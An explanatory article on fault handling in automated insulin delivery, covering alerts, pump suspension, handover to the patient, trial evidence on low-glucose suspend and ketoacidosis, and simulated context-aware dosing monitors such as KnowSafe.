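# Alerts, suspended therapy and handover to the patient in automated medical devices

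## Why a medical device cannot always stop or call for help

An automated medical device measures something in a patient's body and adjusts treatment without waiting for a person to decide. Researchers have worked out the safety questions most fully for automated insulin delivery (AID), in which a glucose sensor, a dosing algorithm and an insulin pump together adjust insulin every few minutes. Most people who wear these systems have type 1 diabetes, so their pancreas no longer makes insulin and they cannot live without an outside supply.

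Suppose an automated insulin system detects at 3 a.m., while the wearer is asleep, that the pump has received a dosing command the algorithm did not issue. If her glucose is 95 mg/dl and falling, stopping the pump is probably right, though it may not be enough, because insulin from the past few hours is still working. (Below 70 mg/dl is too low, or hypoglycaemia; above 180 mg/dl is too high, or hyperglycaemia.) If her glucose is instead 290 mg/dl and rising, she is short of insulin, and stopping the pump makes her worse. The system could sound an alarm, which helps if she wakes. It could also switch to manual control, but nobody would be controlling the pump while she sleeps.

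Something close to the first version has happened, though without the faulty command. In *Confirmation of hypoglycemia in the "dead-in-bed" syndrome* (2010), Tanenberg and colleagues describe a 23-year-old man with an insulin pump and a history of severe lows. His doctors fitted a sensor that stored glucose readings for later study but could not warn him. Twenty hours later he was found dead in his undisturbed bed. The sensor trace, reproduced in *Cardiac implications of hypoglycaemia in patients with diabetes*, shows that after correction doses of insulin, his glucose fell steeply from just after midnight and passed below 30 mg/dl shortly after 2 a.m. This is only one case, and *Electrocardiograpic responses during spontaneous hypoglycaemia in people with type 1 diabetes* reports that autopsies in other sudden night-time deaths of people with type 1 diabetes have found no obvious cause.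 Hypoglycaemia is still suspected in those deaths but has not been proven.

*A Novel CGM Metric-Gradient and Combining Mean Sensor Glucose* reports that night-time low blood glucose usually occurs between about 1 and 4 a.m., and that the physical symptoms are often too weak to wake the sleeper. In *An Overview of Insulin Pumps and Glucose Sensors for the Generalist*, McAdams and Rizvi (2016) describe a 54-year-old man who began testing his blood glucose between 2 and 4 a.m. after a seizure in his sleep. He found readings of 30 to 50 mg/dl, often with no symptoms.

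### How the loop works

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a small sensor under the skin, transmits a glucose reading typically every five minutes. An algorithm on a phone or inside the insulin pump combines each new reading with the recent record of glucose and insulin, calculates a dose and sends the command to the pump, which pushes the insulin through a fine tube under the skin. In the hybrid systems that make up most of the current market, the wearer must still dose for meals (Niu and Lam, 2025, *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*).

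Basal insulin is the steady background supply that balances the glucose the body releases day and night. A bolus is a single larger dose, given for a meal or to correct a high glucose reading. The algorithm raises and lowers the basal supply and, in many systems, adds correction boluses.

To get the amount right it needs two further quantities. Insulin on board is insulin already delivered that has not yet taken effect. This can be a lot, since injected insulin takes up to six hours to absorb completely, according to Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, in *GlucOS*, who built an experimental insulin system of that name and stated the stop-or-warn problem for it. Insulin sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers a given person's glucose. In simplified form, a correction dose is:

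dose = (current glucose − target glucose) ÷ insulin sensitivity − insulin on board

In an invented example, the wearer's glucose is 160 mg/dl, her target is 110, and one unit of insulin normally lowers her glucose by 50. She needs one unit in total. If 0.4 units are still active from earlier doses, the pump gives the other 0.6, and her glucose should settle near 110.

But insulin sensitivity can change. It rises with exercise, or if the pump tube happens to enter a vein. If one unit now lowers the patient's glucose by 100 mg/dl, it takes her to 60, which is hypoglycaemia. She needed only half a unit, and most of that was already active in her body before the pump did anything. The pump kept using her old sensitivity in its calculation, although no component had failed and nobody had attacked the system. Some algorithms re-estimate sensitivity, including the Cambridge one that *Impact of Ultra-Rapid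 Insulin on Boost and Ease-Off* describes, but an estimate based on past readings will lag behind a sudden change.

### Too much insulin and too little

A pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. Severe hypoglycaemia can lead to unconsciousness, seizure or death within hours, and it is treated with sugar, which the pump does not carry. Stopping the pump only withholds future insulin. In the example above, a pump that stops just after the 0.6-unit dose does nothing about the full unit already under the skin. How fast the wearer's glucose recovers depends on how far her body's own glucose release exceeds the effect of that insulin. The British hospital guideline *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital* therefore advises staff not to rely on suspending the pump to treat a low, because it works too slowly. A patient who can manage the pump should take 15 g of fast-acting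 carbohydrate.

Without insulin, acids build up in the blood, a condition called diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA). Venugopalan and colleagues write that DKA kills in days, while an insulin overdose kills in hours. In pump users, the early stages of DKA appear within hours, because a pump holds only rapid-acting insulin and leaves no long-acting reserve in the body. *Effect of Insulin Pump Use on Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Type 1 Diabetes* puts mortality above 90% for untreated DKA and below 2% under modern care, a difference that depends mostly on someone noticing the condition.

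Insulin pump failure can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA). *Trends and outcomes in diabetic ketoacidosis* reports 83 DKA admissions among pump users over ten years at a Norwegian university hospital. Pump failure caused 24 of them, three of which involved an automated system. Because these are counts rather than rates, they do not show how risky a pump is for any one wearer.

Randomised trials give some cause for concern. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* found eight cases of diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA) among 519 trial participants, seven of them in the groups using automated delivery. The pooled rate ratio was 2.24 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 4.42), but it is uncertain because it rests on only eight cases. Another review, *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, traced the DKA cases in its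 trials to failed infusion sets (the tubing and the small tube under the skin) or to people not using the device as directed, rather than to the algorithm's decisions. These findings leave open what the system should do when the correct dose does not reach the patient.

Overdose and underdose differ in how quickly they cause harm and in whether anyone can undo it, so Venugopalan and colleagues make their protections against overdose more aggressive. Over half an hour that seems clearly right, because a short pause does little harm even if the suspected overdose turns out to be false. Over a whole night it is much less clear, because a pump that stops at 11 p.m. and stays off until morning replaces the fast danger of overdose with the slower danger of underdose.

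Many machines don't face this trade-off. If a sensor fails on a bench saw or a factory robot, the control system can cut the power, and the stationary machine is usually harmless. Engineers call this a safe state. A stopped insulin pump does not stay in a safe state for long. Under the same British guideline, staff remove the pump from an unconscious patient whose glucose stays low and, to prevent ketoacidosis, restart insulin once glucose is back to normal. The pump is more like an aircraft in flight, which is still in the air after its engines are switched off.

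### What each response asks of the patient

A device that detects a fault has five broad options, and it can combine them. It can carry on within limits, switch to a simpler fallback, suspend treatment, alert someone, or hand over control.

A device that carries on within limits keeps dosing automatically up to a ceiling, and the patient can sleep through it. This approach requires a roughly accurate sensor and a ceiling that suits the patient's body that night. In the worked example, a ceiling of one unit would have allowed the entire overdose.

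In fallback mode, the device stops adjusting treatment automatically and delivers a simpler, preset treatment, such as the basal rates a clinician programmed for an ordinary day. This also requires no action from a sleeping patient. Fallback is sensible when the sensor drops out and there is no reason to think glucose is far from normal, but it is a poor choice when glucose is already falling, because the device keeps delivering insulin at the preset rate. By breakfast, the patient has to know that the device is no longer correcting high glucose.

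Suspension stops insulin delivery for a set time or until some condition is met. It depends on glucose not already being high and on something restarting the insulin. If glucose is already low, it also depends on someone being able to give the patient sugar.

An alert depends on the patient being awake or wakeable, able to hear the sound, clear-headed enough to understand it, and within reach of whatever she needs. None of this is guaranteed at night. *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes* notes that night alarms may disturb the partner more than the wearer, who often sleeps through them. A 14-year-old in the interview study *Adolescents' and their parents' experiences of using a closed-loop system* had slept through the first bleeps several times and woken only when the device grew louder. This supports using alarms that escalate, and not relying on the first one. The alarm may be the only warning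 for people with impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia, in which the body's own warning signs fade. This condition affects 20–40% of people with type 1 diabetes, according to Bruttomesso, Petrie and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology*.

Handover, or manual mode, requires the most from the patient. Automated dosing stops, and the patient must work out doses, deliver them and keep checking. She needs a way to measure glucose, some means of giving insulin if the pump is the problem, and the knowledge to use both. Guidelines therefore tell users to carry back-up injection devices and learn to test for ketones, the acids that build up in DKA, as *Continuous glucose monitoring, automated insulin delivery, and remote care in adolescents* reports. Bruttomesso and colleagues point out that good automation reduces how much a person needs to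 understand from day to day, but only while the technology works. The device has therefore given her little reason to practise the skills she needs for handover.

Two responses that are each reasonable alone can overcorrect when combined. *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes* describes how glucose can overshoot into the high range when a predicted low both suspends the pump and sets off an alarm, because the patient eats after the pump has already withheld insulin. The patient might eat less if the alert stated that insulin had already stopped.

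### Alerts about a cause and alerts about an effect

A security alert warns a person so that they can limit the harm from an attack or a malfunction. It can report the cause ("an unknown device sent a command") or the effect ("your glucose will soon be low"). Ordinary diabetes equipment already gives both kinds of warning, but doesn't label them as security alerts. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* (Giza, Kotanidou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes glucose alarms from equipment warnings. Glucose alarms sound when the level is out of range, is about to be, or is changing fast. Equipment warnings report a lost sensor, a weak signal, an exit from automatic mode, or an insulin reservoir running low.

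An alert that reports a cause, such as an unknown command sent to an insulin pump, can arrive before any harm has begun. The message might be useful to a network engineer, but it leaves a patient who has just woken at 3 a.m. to work out whether the command delivered insulin and whether she should eat or take glucose tablets, remove the pump, or call the manufacturer.

An effect alert warns the patient about a result, such as low glucose, rather than its cause. She needs sugar whether the source was an attacker, a software bug, a miscounted meal or an evening run, so the warning covers causes that the designers never thought of. Venugopalan and colleagues use a prediction of low glucose as a security alert because low glucose is the most immediate danger. However, the warning comes after the insulin is already in the body, and treating the low does not stop the source from causing another.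 The alert also depends on the sensor. Niu and Lam list false glucose readings among the threats to these systems, along with interference that sets off or silences alerts. If the sensor is wrong, an effect alert may stay quiet while glucose falls, and only a warning about the sensor is then useful. It seems best to treat the two warnings as covering different failures, with the effect alert as the one that a sleepy patient can act on.

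However, every added warning can contribute to alarm fatigue, the slower or absent response to warnings that sets in when too many of them are false, repeated or unhelpful. Giza and colleagues also count switching the warnings off altogether as alarm fatigue. In one survey they cite, about a quarter of parents and caregivers of children with CGMs admitted to leaving repeated alarms unanswered. In most of the studies they reviewed that measured alarm fatigue, its frequency ranged from zero to half of participants, and it reached 60% in the one study that estimated parents' sleep. This range probably reflects differences in how the studies measured alarm fatigue as much as differences between devices.

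Pressure on a glucose sensor during sleep is a common cause of false alarms. When a sleeper lies on her sensor, she squeezes the tissue around it, the glucose in the fluid near the sensor tip drops, and the device reports a low that the rest of her body does not have. If the device responds by suspending insulin, it withholds a dose she needed, and if it sounds an alarm, it wakes her unnecessarily. After a few such nights, she has a fair reason to ignore the next alarm, but she cannot tell from the sound whether it is real.

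## Insulin pumps that stop when glucose is low

An insulin pump that stops by itself can protect a sleeper who does not hear the alarm or has learned to ignore it. Medtronic has sold a pump with this feature outside the United States since 2009, well before pumps that also raise insulin automatically became common. McAdams and Rizvi call it a tiny first step towards a pump that responds to its own sensor, and point out that it works without any action from the patient. Randomised trials show fairly clearly how much a short stop helps and how little harm it does when glucose really is low. They provide less evidence about stopping for other reasons or for longer.

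### Why the pump does not wait for an answer

*Severe Hypoglycemia* (Urakami, 2020), a review of research on children and adolescents, explains that the hormones that normally raise low glucose respond less strongly during sleep, and that people with type 1 diabetes are less likely than healthy people to wake during a low. Recent studies found lows on 15–25% of nights in young patients, and patients, families and caregivers failed to notice about half of them. These figures count lows that people missed, not alarms that they slept through, so they are better evidence against relying on symptoms than against relying on a loud alarm.

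Urakami writes that a seizure can follow when low glucose goes unrecognised for more than two to four hours. A pump that stops insulin near the start of that period may prevent the seizure even if nobody wakes.

In the simplest version, called low-glucose suspend or threshold suspend, the pump sounds an alarm and stops basal insulin when the sensor reading falls to a preset limit, usually 70 mg/dl. The wearer does not have to confirm. If she wakes, she can eat something and restart the pump. If nobody responds, the insulin stays off for up to two hours, and then the pump resumes basal delivery automatically. This keeps her glucose from rising too high if she is unable to respond to the alarm and restart the insulin herself.

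### Trials of the threshold version

Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013) report a three-month trial, ASPIRE In-Home, in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*. They recruited people aged 16 to 70 who had at least two night-time lows during a two-week run-in, and randomly assigned 121 to a pump that suspended insulin automatically and 126 to a pump that did not. Both groups wore the same glucose sensors, so differences between them should come mostly from the automatic suspension.

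The main measure, which combined the depth and duration of each night-time low, was on average 37.5% smaller in the suspension group. Sensor readings were below 70 mg/dl for 6.0% of the night with suspension and 10.0% without it, and readings below 50 mg/dl were 57% less common. Glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months, barely changed in either group. Suspension therefore reduced lows without noticeably raising average glucose. McCoy and Smith (2013), commenting on the trial, call hypoglycaemia the most common important adverse effect of diabetes treatment, which is a reason to value this result even without any improvement in average glucose.

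Night-time lows were also less frequent with suspension, at 1.5 per person per week compared with 2.2 in the control group. This needs explaining, because the pump stops only once glucose is already low. Bergenstal and colleagues suggest that avoiding lows may help the body recover its defences against later ones. Their way of counting lows may also explain some of the difference. They counted a low only if readings stayed at or below 65 mg/dl for more than 20 minutes, and the pump usually stopped at 70, so some lows probably ended too soon to be counted.

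Four people in the control group and nobody in the suspension group had severe hypoglycaemia, meaning a seizure, a coma or a need for medical help. This is encouraging, but four cases are not many, and only one started in the middle of the night. In another, the sensor never read below 76 mg/dl, so a pump set to stop at 70 would have kept delivering insulin.

The trial also provides indirect evidence about unanswered alarms. About 43% of night-time suspensions lasted less than five minutes, presumably because someone woke and restarted the pump. Another 19.6% lasted the full two hours. Only about 3% of daytime suspensions lasted that long, a figure calculated from the trial's counts. Some people may have left the pump off on purpose, but a difference like this between day and night would be expected if sleepers often fail to respond. Over the three months, 111 of the 121 people in the suspension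 group had at least one night-time suspension that lasted the full two hours.

These results have several limitations. Medtronic, which makes the pump, paid for the trial, and its representatives helped collect and analyse the data. Participants knew which pump they had. The sensor that triggered the stop also measured whether the stop had worked, with no independent check. The researchers excluded anyone with more than one severe low in the previous six months, which removed many of the people who might need the feature most.

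An Australian trial published in the same year studied people closer to that group. It followed 95 people, with an average age of about 19, for six months. After adjustment, those with automatic suspension had 9.5 moderate or severe lows per 100 patient-months, compared with 34.2 for those with an ordinary pump. A moderate low was one that required someone else's help. Newswise's *sensor augmented insulin pump therapy reduces rate of severe hypoglycemic events* quotes the investigators as concluding that suspension can help "those most at risk", the people whose warning symptoms have faded.

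The size of that effect is hard to trust. Before the trial began, the suspension group had about six times as many of these lows as the control group (129.6 against 20.7 per 100 patient-months). People who enter a trial after an unusually bad period tend to improve anyway, and statistical adjustment may not remove all of that improvement. The control group also had no glucose sensor, so some of the benefit could have come from seeing glucose readings and hearing alarms rather than from the automatic stop. ASPIRE made a fairer comparison and found a smaller effect, and it is the better guide to what the stop itself contributes.

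### Stopping before the low

A threshold pump stops insulin late, because by the time glucose reaches 70 mg/dl, the insulin that will push it lower is already under the skin. Predictive low-glucose suspend is designed to stop insulin earlier, if glucose is predicted to fall too low based on recent readings.

Suppose three glucose readings, taken five minutes apart, are 118, 112 and 106 mg/dl. At that rate, glucose will reach 70 in half an hour. A predictive pump can stop now, while a threshold pump delivers basal insulin for another 30 minutes. At a basal rate of 0.8 units an hour, stopping early withholds 0.4 units. If one unit lowers this person's glucose by 40 mg/dl, those 0.4 units would have lowered it by 16 mg/dl. Withholding them could keep a mild low from becoming more serious, but it will not offset a large mistaken bolus.

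A home trial of a predictive system in 45 people aged 15 to 45 compared nights with the system on and nights with it off. Glucose readings fell to 60 mg/dl or below on 21% of nights with the system on and 33% of nights with it off. Lows lasting more than two hours decreased by 74%. These matter most if seizures tend to follow long, unnoticed lows.

The system left morning glucose somewhat higher. People woke above 180 mg/dl after 27% of active nights, compared with 21% of control nights, though they woke above 250 after 6% of both. The system stopped insulin on 76% of active nights. Since only a third of control nights included a reading of 60 or below, many of those stops must have come on nights when glucose would not have gone that low. Some may still have prevented a milder low, but others withheld insulin that the person could have used.

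Beck, Raghinaru and colleagues (2014), in *Frequency of Morning Ketosis After Overnight Insulin Suspension*, used the same trial to find out whether people with such a system need to test for ketones every morning. Blood ketones were at or above 0.6 mmol/l, a common cut-off for a raised level, after 11 of the 744 nights with a suspension (1.5%) and after around 1% of control nights. So raised ketones were rare even when insulin was off for two or three hours in total, and not clearly more frequent than after control nights. The trial did not include younger children, so it provides little evidence about them.

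### What two hours without insulin does

Bergenstal and colleagues followed glucose through 1,438 night-time suspensions that lasted the full two hours. In these cases, apparently nobody intervened to restart the pump.

| Sensor glucose | When insulin restarted (2 hours) | Two hours after the restart (4 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 92.6 mg/dl | 168.8 mg/dl |
| Below 70 mg/dl | 33.1% | 3.9% |
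| 70 to 200 mg/dl | 64.8% | 70.2% |
| Above 200 mg/dl | 2.2% | 26.0% |

A third of these people still had low glucose when the pump began giving insulin again. Two hours later few were low, but a quarter were above 200 mg/dl. Stopping the insulin raised glucose slowly, and the effect continued after the pump restarted.

Stopping the pump affects glucose slowly because insulin takes hours to act. During the stop, glucose still depends mostly on insulin delivered earlier. At a basal rate of 0.8 units an hour, a two-hour stop withholds 1.6 units. If each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dl, glucose will eventually be 64 mg/dl higher than it would otherwise have been, but much of that difference will appear after the two hours are over.

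Bergenstal and colleagues write that the suspensions did not result in hyperglycaemia. That is fair for average glucose, which stayed below 180 mg/dl, but not for the quarter of cases above 200. It is unclear how much of the rise the pump caused. Across all qualifying night-time lows, not only those with a two-hour stop, average glucose four hours after the start was 162 mg/dl in the suspension group and 140 in the control group. Glucose also rose a good deal in the control group, which had no automatic stop. Some people probably ate, although the researchers had no record of food during those hours.

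To test the effect of missing insulin more directly, researchers have also stopped pumps when glucose was not low. In an overnight experiment, they turned off basal insulin for two hours on some nights and left it running on others. Evening glucose was similar, but by morning it averaged 191 mg/dl after a stop and 141 mg/dl without one. Blood ketones averaged 0.13 mmol/l with a stop and 0.09 mmol/l without one, a difference too small to matter clinically. The researchers concluded that a two-hour stop is safe even when glucose is high at the start.

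That finding matters for any device that might stop because it suspects a fault, since a false alarm that stops basal insulin for two hours will leave most people with higher glucose but no emergency. It gives some support to time limits on suspension, such as the two-hour limit in low-glucose pumps. It does not support repeating the stop all night, because four stops in a row would interrupt insulin for eight hours, which the experiment did not test.

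### The same stop in two people

The following example is simplified. It treats insulin sensitivity as fixed at 40 mg/dl per unit, ignores food, and assumes that ordinary basal insulin exactly balances the glucose that the body releases. Insulin on board here means insulin beyond that basal supply. If the pump keeps running as usual, then:

expected glucose = current glucose − (insulin on board × 40)

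Person A has a glucose of 110 mg/dl and 2 units of insulin on board, which are expected to lower her glucose by 80, to 30 mg/dl. A threshold pump would do nothing yet because her current reading is normal, but stopping insulin is right because she is heading for a dangerous low.

Stopping the pump is not enough, though. At a basal rate of 0.8 units an hour, a two-hour stop would eventually raise her glucose by 64 mg/dl, from an expected 30 to 94. But the 2 units already in her body will have much of their effect before the missing basal insulin makes a noticeable difference, so she could become very low in the meantime. She needs sugar, which acts much sooner. If one unit of insulin covers 10 g of carbohydrate for her, 15 g raises her glucose by about 60 mg/dl, from 30 to 90. If she eats that much and the pump also stays off for two hours, she will probably be somewhat high in the morning,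 which is acceptable here.

Person B has a glucose of 280 mg/dl and 0.2 units of insulin on board, which should lower it by 8 mg/dl, to 272. She is already short of insulin and would need a correction of about 4 units to reach a target of 110 mg/dl (170 ÷ 40 is 4.25, minus the 0.2 still active). If the pump stops, she misses both that correction and her basal insulin. Two hours without basal insulin would raise her expected glucose by up to 64 mg/dl, to about 336.

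A correctly working low-glucose pump would not stop for person B, since her glucose is far above the limit. Suspension looks so safe in the trials in large part because people whose glucose is low enough to trigger a stop can spare the insulin. Patients would not have that protection if a pump stopped for every suspicious command, or if a low-glucose pump's sensor read far too low. The experiment with deliberate stops suggests that person B could probably have one two-hour interruption without developing ketoacidosis. She would still be worse off, and a second stop would begin with higher glucose and less insulin in her body.

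Suspension also doesn't help person B, even when it works as intended, because she needs more insulin. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes a trial in 38 children that compared a two-way automated system with predictive suspension. Preschool children spent 6 percentage points more of their time between 70 and 180 mg/dl with the two-way system than with suspension, and school-age children spent 14 points more. Much of the problem that remained with suspension was therefore high glucose, which needed more insulin.

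### When the insulin stays off

Experiments, mainly in adults, show that a pump can be off for several hours before blood ketones rise above normal. Glucose usually starts to climb first, as insulin from earlier doses wears off. Ketones follow some hours later, and ketoacidosis can develop if nobody replaces the insulin. The delay helps only if someone notices the problem, and a person who goes to bed just after her supply fails may sleep through most of that time.

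A planned suspension ends on a timer, but an interruption caused by a failed infusion set has no time limit. McAdams and Rizvi warn that a kinked or blocked set can quickly lead to extreme hyperglycaemia. In ASPIRE, nobody developed DKA, but three people in the suspension group had an infusion-set failure that led to glucose above 300 mg/dl with raised ketones. The control group had no such failures during the same period, although two had occurred in the run-in, before anyone used automatic suspension. Three cases are too few to attribute the failures to automatic suspension, but they show that infusion-set failures caused worse highs in this trial than the automatic suspensions did.

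Full automated insulin delivery also raises the question of diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA) risk. In the 2025 meta-analysis *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, seven of the eight DKA cases were in the automated groups. Its summary says that automation did not increase adverse events, but it concludes that automation may increase the risk of DKA in some young people, which fits its numbers better.

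A rough calculation suggests that the excess of DKA cases in the automated groups is worth investigating but less certain than the published confidence interval implies. That interval, for the rate ratio, excludes 1, which would normally suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation. Across all the trials in the review, 58% of participants received automated delivery. If automation made no difference and cases were distributed in proportion to participants, seven or more of the eight cases would occur in the automated groups about 9% of the time. The six trials that supplied the DKA data may have divided their participants differently, which would change this figure.

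*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review from August 2026, is more reassuring. It attributes severe events to infusion sets and non-adherence rather than the algorithm, and finds no consistent concentration of these events in the automated groups. Its own table makes that finding harder to accept, because all five DKA cases for which the group is clear were in the automated groups. The trials it cites to support its explanation account for three of those cases. The other two, both from a six-month trial of the Cambridge algorithm, have no stated cause. The review also does not independently confirm the earlier meta-analysis, because four of the five cases come from trials included in both.

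One possible explanation for an excess of DKA is that some trials compared a pump with injections. In one two-year trial of newly diagnosed children, most of the control group injected their insulin. Injections usually include a long-acting insulin and don't rely on a tube that can block. An excess in such a trial could therefore come from wearing a pump, with or without an algorithm. This does not account for the two unexplained cases, because both groups in the Cambridge trial wore pumps.

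Even when the infusion set is clearly at fault, the algorithm affects what happens next. It calculates insulin on board from the doses the pump has sent, and it cannot directly measure how much reached the body. Suppose person B's tube has come loose, and the pump counts 2 units as active when they have leaked onto her skin. The algorithm calculates a correction of 2.25 units instead of 4.25, and that dose leaks away too. Stopping the pump or giving more insulin through the same tube will not help her. She needs an injection with a pen or syringe and a new infusion set, neither of which the pump can provide.

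In a 13-week trial of children aged two to five, also covered in the 2026 review, 60% of those using automated delivery had an adverse event, compared with 32% of those receiving standard care. Most of the difference came from high glucose after infusion-set problems, sometimes with raised ketones. Children this young cannot replace the set or give an injection, so the alarm has to reach an adult who can.

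## Monitors that judge an insulin command by the patient's state

A low-glucose pump reacts only to glucose and can only withhold insulin. A monitor that also tracked insulin on board could tell person A from person B, and could block a command to stop insulin as well as an overdose. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) designed such a monitor and tested it on simulated patients in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*. They call it context-aware because it checks each command against the patient's present state.

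The monitor sits between the dosing algorithm and the pump. Every five minutes it receives the sensor reading and the algorithm's command, and either passes the command on or replaces it. It doesn't need to distinguish bad commands caused by an attacker from those caused by a software bug. In the simulations, about three hours passed on average between a fault and a dangerous glucose level, so there is usually time to intervene.

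### Which command is unsafe, and when

Zhou and colleagues start from the harm and work backwards. The accidents they want to prevent are the complications of low and high glucose, which follow from too much insulin or too little. Four quantities describe the patient: glucose, its trend, insulin on board, and its trend. The algorithm can increase insulin, decrease it, stop it or keep it the same. The researchers went through the combinations and wrote twelve rules for those that could lead to harm. Four of the rules, in plain words:

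| Glucose | Insulin on board | Unsafe command | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above target and rising | Low and falling | Decrease insulin | Too little insulin |
| Above target | Low | Stop insulin | Too little insulin |
| Below target and falling | High and rising | Increase insulin | Too much insulin |
| Below a set minimum | Any | Anything except stopping | Too much insulin |

Two of these rules flag giving less insulin as a mistake. Leaving the rate unchanged can also be unsafe, and another rule flags it when glucose is high and rising and little insulin is on board.

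To let software check the rules, the researchers write them in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on measurements that change over time. The rule against stopping becomes:

always: (glucose > target and insulin on board < β) → do not stop insulin

"Always" means the rule applies at every reading while the system runs. The threshold β defines "low" insulin on board, and the researchers leave it unset until they fit it to a patient.

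In the earlier example, person B has a glucose of 280 mg/dl, a target of 110 and 0.2 units of insulin on board. If β is 1 unit for her (an invented value), the monitor blocks a command to stop insulin, because her glucose is above target and she has less than 1 unit on board. Person A has a glucose of 110 and 2 units on board. Her glucose is not above target, so the rule does not apply and she gets the stop she needs. If person B had 3 units on board, the monitor would allow the stop at 280, because that insulin should bring her down to about 160.

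The rules catch bad commands but leave gaps, so the monitor still relies on the dosing algorithm to issue good ones. A few minutes later, person A's glucose might be 105 and falling, with 1.9 units of insulin on board, also falling. The monitor would now block an increase, but none of the twelve rules would stop her basal insulin until her glucose fell below the set minimum. A predictive low-glucose pump might well stop it sooner.

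### Fitting the thresholds to one person

The right β depends on how strongly insulin affects the patient. To find it, Zhou and colleagues inject faults into a simulated controller, keep the runs that end in dangerous glucose levels, and look for the tightest β that covers all of them. Suppose stopping insulin led to dangerous glucose levels in runs where the patient had 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 units on board. A β just above 0.9 covers all three. A β of 3 would too, but it would also block many harmless stops.

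The fitting procedure measures the margin r by which each dangerous run falls inside the rule. For the rule against stopping, r is β minus the insulin on board. The procedure then minimises the average of this penalty:

penalty = e^(−r) + r − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2r))

A run that falls inside the rule by 2 units adds a penalty of about 1.2, while a run that the rule misses by 2 units adds about 5.4. The penalty is smallest at a margin of about half a unit. This favors a threshold close to the dangerous runs and heavily penalizes a threshold that misses any of them.

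The monitor missed far fewer hazards when its thresholds were fitted to the individual patient. For the three patients whose results the researchers list, thresholds learned from other people missed 21 to 28% of hazards, while thresholds learned from the patient's own simulated data missed at most 2%. The data also had to include faults, because with thresholds fitted to fault-free data the monitor gave no alert in 9% of the simulations where one was due.

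That is awkward in practice, because a real wearer's records will contain few serious faults. Someone would have to simulate her from a few days of data and inject faults into the simulation. Her thresholds would then depend on the simulation's accuracy, and they could become wrong when exercise or illness changed her insulin sensitivity.

### How well the 2021 monitor worked

Zhou and colleagues used two simulators with ten patient profiles each. Glucosym, whose profiles come from real adults with type 1 diabetes, ran with the open-source dosing algorithm OpenAPS. The UVA-Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts for testing before human trials, ran with a simpler controller. Each run covered about 12 hours without meals or exercise, like a night after dinner. The injected faults froze a value, set it to zero, pushed it to its maximum or minimum, or added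 an error to it.

With no monitor, 33.9% of the Glucosym runs became hazardous. The share ranged from 6.7% to 92.4% depending on the patient, which is a good reason to set thresholds for each one.

The table compares the fitted monitor with three alternatives. The decision tree and the neural network learned from examples of safe and unsafe commands, and the one-step predictor estimated the glucose level that would follow the next dose. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a monitor catches most hazards and raises few false alarms.

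| Monitor | F1, Glucosym | F1, UVA-Padova | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware, fitted | 0.97 | 0.98 | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 0.81 | 0.62 | 40.3% | 227 |
| Neural network | 0.86 | 0.67 | 39.0% | 177 |
| One-step predictor | 0.73 | 0.96 | 4.3% | 123 |

The fitted monitor gave about two hours' warning on average. The machine-learning monitors warned about 40 minutes earlier but prevented fewer hazards, largely because they often intervened when nothing was wrong. An unneeded intervention changes how much insulin the patient gets, which can create a new hazard.

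The fitted monitor's false-positive rate was 1% or less per reading, but 12% per run in one simulator and 10% in the other. If each run stands for a night, that is a false alarm every eight to ten nights, which is tolerable if the monitor adjusts a dose without sounding an alarm, but much less so if it wakes the patient.

In the other 46% of cases, the patient still reached a dangerous glucose level. Zhou and colleagues do not break these cases down, but the monitor missed only about 1% of hazardous runs, so in nearly all of these cases it must have raised an alarm and then failed to fix the problem.

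The researchers explain that they had only an insulin pump, which cannot undo an overdose. When there was too little insulin, the monitor gave the same maximum dose whatever the patient's state. They chose this crude correction so that every monitor in the comparison would respond in the same way.

The simulated patients did not wake up and eat sugar, so the 54% measures what the pump could do unaided. With two hours' warning, a person has plenty of time to eat 15 g of carbohydrate. The remaining cases are therefore a fairly strong reason for such a monitor to alert someone as well as change the dose, at least when it predicts low blood glucose.

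### KnowSafe: planning the way back

*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023, last revised 2025) replaced the fixed correction with a planned one. Two neural networks forecast glucose, one over the next 30 minutes and the other over two hours. If either forecast leaves the range of 70 to 180 mg/dl, the correction must be made before the time at which glucose is predicted to do so.

The software next looks for a safe route back to the target range. Starting from the patient's current state, it tries many small random steps, discarding any that would need glucose to change unrealistically fast, until a chain of steps reaches the target. Another neural network turns that route into insulin doses. Its training penalises doses that break the rules, such as an increase when the patient's state means insulin should stop. If the patient's glucose drifts too far from the planned route, the software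 plans again.

KnowSafe also warns the patient and offers her the plan, which she can carry out herself or leave to the device. It alerts her or her doctor again if it finds no safe route or runs out of time. This order seems sensible for a sleeping patient, since the device can act without her and still send an alert if its correction fails.

Of 17,640 simulations, 6,545 became hazardous without protection. KnowSafe prevented 92.8% of those hazards. Among the hazardous runs it did not prevent, glucose rose above 180 mg/dl in 428 and fell below 70 mg/dl in 44. These failures were mild, with glucose going no higher than 201.6 mg/dl and no lower than 65.7 mg/dl.

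For comparison, the researchers built a monitor that used only rules, much like the 2021 design, and it prevented 50.9% of hazards. Its failures are the best available clue to the unexplained 46% in the earlier study. Glucose ended up too high in 27% of runs and too low in 22%, including 6% where it fell below 54 mg/dl. A rule can require more insulin without specifying how much, which Zhou and colleagues think explains many of the failures.

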